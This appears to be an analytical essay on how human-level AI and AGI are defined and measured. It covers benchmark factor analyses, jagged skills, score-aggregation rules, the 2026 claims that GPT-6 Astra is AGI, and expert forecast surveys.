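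No single capability number for people can fit the scores in this table. Under Epoch AI's formula, a test taker with a higher *C* should do better on every benchmark, as long as higher capability raises the expected score on each. But Model D scores above people on the physics benchmark and below them on the clock benchmark. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had this problem when it put people and AI models on one scale, and it removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

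Ilić and Gignac point out that in people the general factor appears at every level of ability, so they would use "general" for skills that correlate, whatever their level. By that definition, a group of very weak models could have general intelligence. This use of the word is reasonable in psychology, but it means that a general factor is no evidence that a model has reached human level.

METR's comparison of time horizons across domains shows the same pattern in real systems. Horizons for operating a computer were far shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew about as fast. A model that was better at software and reasoning would usually have been better at operating a computer too, so these would look like a single skill in a factor analysis.

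Such a large gap may have a narrow cause. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubts that this explains the similar gap on WebArena, where models could read a page's underlying text instead of looking at a picture of it. The size of the gap on OSWorld is also uncertain, because METR had only overall scores and had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

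### Jagged intelligence

In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that solve hard mathematical problems but fail at very easy ones. One of his examples was a model's answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. He contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving improve more or less together from birth to adulthood.

Newer models rarely make that mistake, but they make others like it. In late 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues showed that the best models still couldn't answer elementary questions consistently. But the same generation of models does well on very long programming tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark on which models work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%.

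Popular benchmarks can hide this unevenness. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the single large factor it finds as a sign that many of them measure much the same thing. If nine of ten benchmarks test academic knowledge and reasoning, being unable to read a clock will hardly change a model's average.

### Why the gaps appear

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and their scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. In that world, a gap such as difficulty reading clocks could last for years if nobody trained models to read them.

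The smaller second factor in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent explanation. Models that score highly on it are good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because most of the top scorers were versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and its models were not exceptional at mathematics without similar work on it. Epoch AI calls this factor only borderline significant, and considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence for the contingent explanation.

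Some skills get more training than others, partly because reinforcement learning is easier on tasks that a program can check. Karpathy has linked the peaks in models' abilities to such tasks. METR expects real work to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks in the same field, because benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on.

Training data affects the gaps for skills other than reading clocks, too. For example, almost nobody writes down how they recognised a colleague's mood. People pick up such skills by living among others, even without a description.

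A third cause is that most models stop learning after training. Karpathy has compared them to a colleague with amnesia who starts every day without remembering the last. A new employee may be less useful than a model in her first hour but far more useful after a year. METR says its time horizons are closer to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do than to what a professional who knows the job could do. Notes and other memory in the harness can help, as the large difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows. But keeping track of one game is much easier than learning a job.

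### Are the gaps narrowing?

The answer depends partly on how we measure the gap between skills. Suppose a model's time horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for operating a computer, and both double every four months. After three years they are about 850 hours and 17 hours. The software horizon is still 50 times as long, and computer use is still just under two years behind, while the difference has grown from 98 minutes to more than 800 hours. But for an office worker whose computer tasks never take more than an hour, the gap has almost stopped mattering.

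When two skills grow at different rates, even the ratio between them changes. METR found that self-driving improves much more slowly than other skills, so the ratio between a skill that doubles every four months and self-driving grows about fivefold each year.

Krakauer thinks language models are becoming more specialised. He divided them into periods and analysed the same four benchmarks in each. For models from March 2023 to March 2024, the largest component explained 92% of the variance in scores. It explained 80% over the next six months and 64% after that, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a change statistically.

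The share could also fall without any increase in specialisation. Suppose each score is the sum of general strength and an independent specialised part, and that the spread between models is three times as large in general strength as in the specialised part. Variance is the square of the spread, so general strength accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance in each score, and any two tests correlate at 0.9. By the formula above, the largest component of four tests explains 92.5%. If the leading models then become more similar in general strength until the two spreads are equal, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the component's share to 62.5%, even though the models are exactly as specialised as before.

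Krakauer also removed the general factor from his five-benchmark data and found that the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But when the factor weights five tests almost equally, as his does, removing it forces the average to be about −0.25, because a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. The pairs of scores that were still positively correlated are more informative. These were hard mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming exercises.

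Some gaps between skills have narrowed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was within one point of the general index, closer than for earlier versions. Claude's lead in software engineering remained. AI scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also rose from 3% to above the human average in less than a year.

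Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that we should expect large gaps between AI skills to persist. Some tasks are hard to check, and others depend on context that a model lacks, such as what a company tried last year and why it failed. More computing power doesn't automatically remove either obstacle.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, argued in *The Shape of AI* (2025) that a single bottleneck can keep a system from doing a job even if it is superhuman at the rest, and that AI companies therefore concentrate on these weaknesses. When they fix one, the system can suddenly do much more. For example, models could already write the text for slide presentations, and better image generation let them make the slides too.

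Toner and Mollick can both be right, because companies can remove one bottleneck after another while AI continues to lag on tasks that are hard to check. It is hard to tell whether AI's skills are becoming more even overall, because test designers lose interest in a gap once it closes and look for new ones.

### Is human intelligence general?

Some critics think comparing AI with people is misguided because human intelligence is specialised. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly thinks people don't have general-purpose minds and AI won't either.

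His conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. A machine that beat people on every dimension, including remembering where acorns are, would be smarter than people however the dimensions were weighted.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that evolution fitted people for the skills they needed to survive. Walking feels easier to us than chess because our ancestors had to walk, although chess is much easier for a computer. They say we call our range of abilities "general" because we can't see what lies outside it. LeCun, a co-author, had already made this argument in public.

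Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, as their main example. He is not good at chess compared with the best programs, and writing a program that plays much better than he does is no longer particularly difficult. They conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at chess.

This is a good argument against treating the best human as the limit of what is possible. It has less bearing on generality, which is how many things someone can do or learn. A person who plays chess, cooks, drives and speaks two languages has a wide range even if a specialised machine beats her at each.

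Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the range of things people can learn to do well is also narrow, citing animals that navigate by echolocation. But some blind people have learned to echolocate by clicking their tongues, though not as well as bats. The example therefore shows a limit on how good people get, but also that they can learn a skill evolution did not prepare them for.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would act well in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis thinks a general system only has to be able, in principle, to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains can do this and calls them "extremely general".

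Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time, memory or attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also think it far from obvious that brains meet Hassabis's condition even in principle. Real limits are worth taking into account, because an old home computer with unlimited time and memory could run any learning program, yet nobody would call it as general as a person. People stand out for how much they learn in one lifetime from few examples. But Hassabis is right that a mind can be general without being good at everything.

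### What the No Free Lunch theorem assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem weighted equally.

The same reasoning applies to prediction. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the last. After 000, the string can be 0000 or 0001. If both are equally likely, a program that continues the pattern is right half the time, and so is one that always breaks it.

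The theorem's result depends on weighting all problems equally. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ strings of 1,024 zeros and ones, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ computer programs shorter than 1,000 such digits. So fewer than one string in 16 million has enough of a pattern for a program even slightly shorter than the string to write it out. The theorem's average therefore consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to learn. Weather, grammar and disease all have patterns, and a method that looks for patterns can do better on them than one that doesn't.

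The theorem does rule out a system that is best at every computable problem, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, but it doesn't rule out one that is better than people at everything people do. They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them, so a specialist should beat it. That holds if each task has to be learned separately. But if learning to read helps with law, medicine and history, a generalist has to learn it only once, while three specialists would each have to learn it. Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds differ in how much tasks share, and benchmark scores have not settled which is closer to the truth.

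Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They want to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, which most benchmarks don't do. But learning speed can be as uneven as skill. A system might pick up a programming language in a minute and take months to learn to fold laundry, so someone still has to choose which tasks to test.

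### General relative to which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes that choice part of the definition. He argues that it makes no sense to call a system generally intelligent without specifying a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. A system's generality is then its average performance:

the sum, over all tasks, of (how often the task comes up × how well the system does it).

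Suppose a system scores 98% on written questions and 50% on reading clocks, and we call it general if it averages at least 90%. It qualifies with an average of 93.2% if a tenth of its tasks involve clocks, but its average falls to 83.6% if three-tenths do.

Majumdar applies the same criticism to "human-level intelligence". People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the results. He concludes that the phrase can't define AGI. His criticism is convincing when someone uses the phrase by itself, but a claim that names the people, the task and the conditions avoids the problem. Majumdar's own framework shows what such a claim has to contain.

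He also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality. Whether this is worrying depends on what counts as small, and he defines two measures. One is the share of tasks that change. If performance runs from 0 to 100% and 1% of the tasks are replaced, the average can't fall by more than one percentage point, so only a system that barely qualified as general could stop counting as general.

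The other measure is how much each task changes. If every clock in the test gets slightly unusual hands, each task changes only a little, but a model that could read only ordinary clocks may fail all of them. Jagged systems are vulnerable to this kind of change, and people can be too, such as when they type on a foreign keyboard.

Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The system itself can't do so either. He bases this on classical theorems about what programs can determine about other programs. These theorems rule out a method that is right about every system, but they don't rule out ordinary testing. If a system succeeds at 900 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from a stated mix, its true success rate on that mix is probably between 88% and 92%. This is enough to compare it with people who did the same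 tasks, though the estimate doesn't apply to a different mix.

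## How many skills must a system match to count as human-level?

Majumdar's weighted average is only one way to turn a list of scores into a single answer. Other rules can give the opposite answer from the same scores.

Suppose we measure ten skills as percentages of human level. A system scores 150% on eight of them, including mathematics, programming and writing. It scores 90% on following a conversation in a noisy room and 20% on learning a job from experience. The table applies four rules to these scores.

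| Rule | Calculation | Result | Human-level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest skill | The smallest of the ten scores | 20% | No |
| Average the skills | (8 × 150 + 90 + 20) / 10 | 131% | Yes |
| Cap each skill at 100%, then average | (8 × 100 + 90 + 20) / 10 | 91% | Almost |
| Count the skills at 100% or more | 8 of 10 | A majority | Yes |

The rules also differ in which kinds of progress raise the result. If developers doubled the scores on the eight strong skills to 300%, the plain average would rise to 251%, and the other three results would stay the same. If they instead raised the weakest skill from 20% to 100%, the plain average would rise only to 139%, but the capped average would reach 99% and the lowest score would rise to 90%.

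Three of the four results depend on how we divide up the skills. We could replace "learning a job from experience" with ten entries, such as remembering customers' preferences and not repeating last week's mistakes. If the system scores 20% on each, it matches people at only 8 of 19 skills, which is no longer a majority. The plain average falls to 78% and the capped average to 57%, while the lowest score is still 20%. Whoever writes the list can therefore change the verdict without changing the system, unless the rule is to take the lowest score.

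### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the capped average. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones using more than a century of factor analysis. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

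| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, although developers had released much stronger ones by then.

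GPT-5 also fails under two of the other rules, because its lowest score is zero and it gets full marks for only two abilities. We can't calculate an average without the cap, because the capped scores don't show how far GPT-5 exceeds an educated adult at mathematics. That average would have reached 100 if GPT-5 had scored 315% of human level both at mathematics and at reading and writing.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a high total can hide a near-zero score in an important area. This is a fair criticism of totals below 100, because a total of 90 could mean that a system is slightly weak at everything or that it can't form lasting memories. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and they publish the ten scores so that readers can see where a model is weak.

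The objection doesn't affect their definition of AGI itself. A system can reach 100 only with full marks for all ten abilities, so the capped average and the lowest skill give the same answer there. The weights affect only scores below 100. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would be 44 instead of 57. Leaving out memory storage would make the total 63.

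*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a family of averages with an adjustable penalty for unevenness. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the result is

((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak skills count for more, and as *p* goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For the ten-skill system, with each skill capped at 100%, the result is 91% when *p* is 1, 84% as *p* approaches 0, and 71% when *p* is −1. According to the paper, the lowest score alone is too crude for most purposes because it changes only when the weakest skill improves. The paper suggests looking at results for a range of *p* values.

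However, when *p* is 0 or less, a single score of zero makes the whole result zero, so the paper replaces zeros with one millionth. If scores run from 0 to 1, GPT-5's result at *p* = 0 is then about 15%. The choice of one millionth is arbitrary, and using one thousandth for GPT-5's one missing ability would roughly double the result, to about 31%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge from the ten abilities, and describe their subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A total score of 100 would therefore not show that a system could do most jobs. It also wouldn't satisfy LeCun. NDTV reports that in his reply to Musk he also complained that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

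### All tasks, most tasks and most paid work

Company definitions differ by a word or two. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that people often see AGI as the point where AI matches human performance "at all tasks". Google's definition asks for AI at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks". The first is the rule of the lowest skill and the second is a majority rule, so the ten-skill system fails Microsoft's test but passes Google's.

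Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more precise majority rule. It rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one as well as the top 10%, and a "Virtuoso" one as well as the top 1%. To count as a Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks. If a system matches the top 1% of skilled adults at four skills out of ten and the median at four more, it is a Competent AGI but not a Virtuoso one, however poor it is at the other two.

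Aguilera Briones (2026) recounts in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Morris and colleagues placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, best matched what people had previously meant by "AGI".

Fletcher and Khan object that the framework doesn't settle which tasks should count or how to sample them. Morris and colleagues make any single threshold less important by treating AGI as a path with several levels, and they favour realistic tasks over tidy benchmarks. But each level still needs a list of tasks, and dividing one skill into ten, as in the earlier example, can change whether a system matches humans on a majority of them.

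OpenAI's charter also uses a majority, but of "economically valuable work" rather than skills. A system can be better than people at most skills without being better at most jobs, because most jobs need several skills. For example, if a system is better than people at eight of ten skills, and every job uses three of the ten, only 56 of the 120 possible jobs avoid both of the system's weak skills. If all combinations of skills are equally common, the system is better than people at fewer than half of the jobs.

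Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested measuring this with an "Economic Turing Test", in which an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI and passes if the employer decides to hire it. He would call AI "transformative AI" once it can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they account for. The weighting matters because a system could pass for most job titles but fail for the higher-paid jobs that account for half the money.

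Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's definition contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. For example, people earn nothing for looking after an elderly parent at home, but nursing home staff are paid for the same care. Her objection is a good reason not to treat the charter as a definition of intelligence, but it is weaker if the aim is to predict unemployment, because paid work is then the right thing to count.

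Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and said that it doesn't matter whether anyone declares it. But the declaration has mattered in contracts. According to Fletcher and Khan, leaked documents show that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profits before OpenAI could declare AGI. That threshold doesn't measure skills, and Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold can give companies a reason to delay the declaration, whatever their systems can do.

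### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

Earlier in 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put himself at "70 to 80% there" on AGI. According to R&D World, he expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be jagged, but with a "floor" that covered almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This is close to the rule of the lowest skill, applied only to computer work.

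According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" when OpenAI released the model on 3 September, but left readers to decide for themselves. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". That is also a majority rule, but it counts people's definitions instead of skills.

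Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot (2026) notes that this was his second such declaration of the year and suspects that he was trying to sell more chips. The earlier time, he gave a definition that R&D World calls modest, which required an AI agent to create an app that briefly becomes popular and is worth a billion dollars. He put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero. Under this definition, an agent needs only one such success to qualify, however weak its other skills are.

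The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man's September statement specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Nilsson's employment test. It found evidence that Astra had several of the proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra for others. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. It also stated that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

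It lists scores for Astra of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It is hard to judge from these whether Astra is human-level, because none of them is measured relative to human performance. The AutomationBench score would put Astra ahead of professionals if they would score 30%, but far behind if they would score 90%. Without human baselines, we can't apply any of the four rules, including the one that takes the lowest skill.

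The society also warns against crediting one system with everything a company's systems can do, because this hides gaps in that system's abilities. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

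One test in the comparison has an explicit rule for combining results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and said success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these tasks in his reply to Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions". In *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Forrester replies that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. Forrester also notes that Marcus helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and accuses him of moving the goalposts.

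Forrester, a consultancy, had published its own criteria 13 months earlier, which is better than choosing a definition after seeing the model. The criteria require AI to learn new skills, collaborate and build its own tools. In Forrester's view, Astra comfortably passed the tool-building test because it wrote its own programs to solve unfamiliar games. It barely passed the learning test, because what it learned disappeared at the end of the run, and it was weakest at collaboration. Despite these weaknesses, Forrester concludes that AGI is here.

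The criteria are lenient, though. Forrester's first stage of AGI only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which hardly fits the word "general". Forrester also gives Astra credit for learning that lasts one session, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' test of long-term memory requires a system to keep what it has learned. If Forrester's description is right, Astra would presumably lose marks on that test and fall short of 100, unless the examiners let it rely on notes. Brockman would allow notes, since he told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a system stores memories in the model itself or in a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt.

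Other critics apply the strictest rule. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure refutes the claim only if AGI has to match people at everything, which neither OpenAI's definition nor Google's requires.

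Aguilera Briones tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against several families of definitions. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on mental tests and on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it couldn't be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He used sources from 2024 and 2025 and did all the scoring himself, so his results don't establish whether Astra qualifies, but they do show that the same facts can lead to different verdicts under different definitions.

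### Do people pass the test themselves?

The most careful argument that AI has reached human level came before Astra. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). In a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

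Chen and colleagues ask what general intelligence would have to mean to fit a range of real and imaginary minds, from Einstein to aliens, rather than starting from a definition. They assume that people have it, and set aside the view that nobody does, which is similar to Goldfeder and colleagues' position. They argue that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence, though at different levels and with different strengths. If people can fall short in some areas and still qualify, machines should be able to as well.

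Suppose human level means the median person, and people's scores on ten skills follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5, roughly as scores on mental tests do. Only one person in 11 would then reach the median on all ten skills, while about 45% would reach it on at least six. If the lowest skill determined whether someone was human-level, most people would therefore not qualify, which makes this a strange rule for identifying ordinary human intelligence.

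But people's weak skills are rarely as weak as the ten-skill system's. Someone slightly below the median at three skills can still hold a job and run a household, but a worker who learns from experience at a fifth of the normal rate may never become useful. Showing that some shortfalls are acceptable doesn't show that large ones are. Chen and colleagues ask whether AI has the "core cognitive abilities" at levels comparable to people's, so the answer depends on which abilities count as core.

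Memory is the hardest case. People with severe amnesia can't form lasting new memories, but many can still talk, reason and calculate, and few of us would say they lack general intelligence. But most of them couldn't do an ordinary job. A model with the same memory deficit might therefore be intelligent in Chen and colleagues' sense and still fall well short of the standard in OpenAI's charter.

Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that language models lack agency because they act only when a user gives them a task. They agree, but argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. OpenAI's charter, however, specifies "highly autonomous" systems. Chen and colleagues also accuse critics who always predict failure just beyond the latest success of "perpetual scepticism". That criticism is fair when critics change their test after every success, but it doesn't apply to someone who has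 required the same skill all along.

A reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because a child has general intelligence but wouldn't meet any of the company definitions of AGI. They finish by calling current language models AGI, and a reader with OpenAI's definition in mind would take this as a much bigger claim than they have argued for.

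In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, distinguishes more clearly between generality and level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He thinks AGI arrived with those models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. By his standard, the ten-skill system would still be general, though not human-level, if it scored 5% on every skill.

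### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region has no exact border, but a driver in New York still knows that she isn't there yet and should head west. Her passengers can argue about whether they have arrived only once they are close. On this view, the arguments in 2026 about whether AI has reached AGI show that AGI is vaguely defined and that AI is near it, but not that the idea never made sense.

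Like other vague terms, "human-level" has clear cases as well as borderline ones. All four rules count a system as human-level if all ten skills are at or above human level, and none does if all ten are below it. None of the rules contradicts itself, so disagreement between people who use different rules doesn't show that "human-level" is incoherent. Brockman's experience also fits Irving's comparison. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI was here, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

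The comparison works best for a system whose skills all improve together. If the ten skills are always level, they all reach 100% at the same time, so every rule gives the same date. People could still disagree about whether 90% is close enough, but if the skills double every year, they would go from 90% to 100% in less than two months.

A system with uneven skills is like a convoy of ten cars, with eight in San Francisco, one in Nevada and one still in Ohio. Whether the convoy has arrived depends on whether we mean most of the cars or all of them, and defining the Bay Area's boundary more exactly wouldn't settle that. "Human-level" is similarly ambiguous rather than vague, because it could mean matching humans at most skills or at all of them, and each meaning can be precise.

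Ambiguity can also produce a much longer dispute. If every skill of the ten-skill system doubles once a year, the eight strong ones reached human level about seven months ago, and the weakest will reach it in about two years and four months. The majority rule and the lowest-skill rule therefore give different answers for almost three years. If learning from experience doubles only every four years, they do so for about ten. So people can disagree about whether AI has reached human level even when the last skill isn't close. They were already arguing about this in 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in an essay that AGI had arrived.

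Drivers going from New York to the Bay Area can agree to head west without agreeing on where the Bay Area begins, because all of it is to the west. AI developers may not share a direction. They can raise a system's plain average across skills by improving its mathematics, but that doesn't raise its lowest skill, learning from experience. Two companies that both say they are building human-level AI could therefore spend their money on different skills without getting closer to each other's goal.

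## What do forecasts of human-level AI predict?

A forecast of human-level AI depends on the same choice between matching people at most skills and at all skills. Even when two questions both use the word "all", the forecast dates can be more than half a century apart. Since 2016, AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will outperform people at everything, using two versions of the question.

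One question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about full automation of labour, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions exclude cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both are about when automation will be feasible, not when anyone will adopt it.

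*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than humans (HLMI) by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation (full automation) only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that reach the first milestone should also have reached the second, or be close to it. The other surveys in the series found similar gaps.

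| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away. The newest result, in the last row, was published in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. The survey's authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

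### Why similar questions get different answers

If HLMI implies full automation, full automation must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, so they should have given full automation at least a 50% chance by then too. Individual researchers didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because Grace and colleagues often put different versions of a question to different random groups.

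Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This difference probably explains little of the gap by itself. A researcher who lowered a 50% chance by 2047 to 25% for this reason alone would have to think there was a 50% chance of a disruption big enough to prevent automation.

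Before answering the full-automation question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may give a later date than someone who has read only the words "every task". People may also think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

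Some respondents may have answered a question about adoption, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, makes this mistake when it describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. If specialists who study these surveys misread the question, respondents could easily have done so too.

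Another possible reason is that machines could do every task in a job before they could combine the tasks. But learning to combine them seems unlikely to take another 56 years.

The predicted date also depends on how the survey asks for it. The survey gave half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the others fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely HLMI was by then. The first group's answers gave a 50% date of 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's gave 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so their well-known 2047 estimate gives both equal weight.

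News reports often leave out this uncertainty. The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives only the earlier of the survey's two main dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that this was common, and combined the two questions into a single estimate. This discourages people from picking the date they prefer, but it is hard to say what event the combined estimate predicts.

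A looser definition produces much earlier dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The wording is one reason for the difference, since AI that lacks some skills could still do "a wide range" of tasks but not "every task." The poll was also small and almost two years newer than the last AI Impacts survey.

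### What has to happen for each forecast to come true

Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, defines "weakly general AI" by a list of specific tests rather than by "every task". A single system has to pass a typed imitation game, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. It must also have seen fewer than ten SAT papers in training, so a language model trained on thousands could fail even if it is excellent at mathematics.

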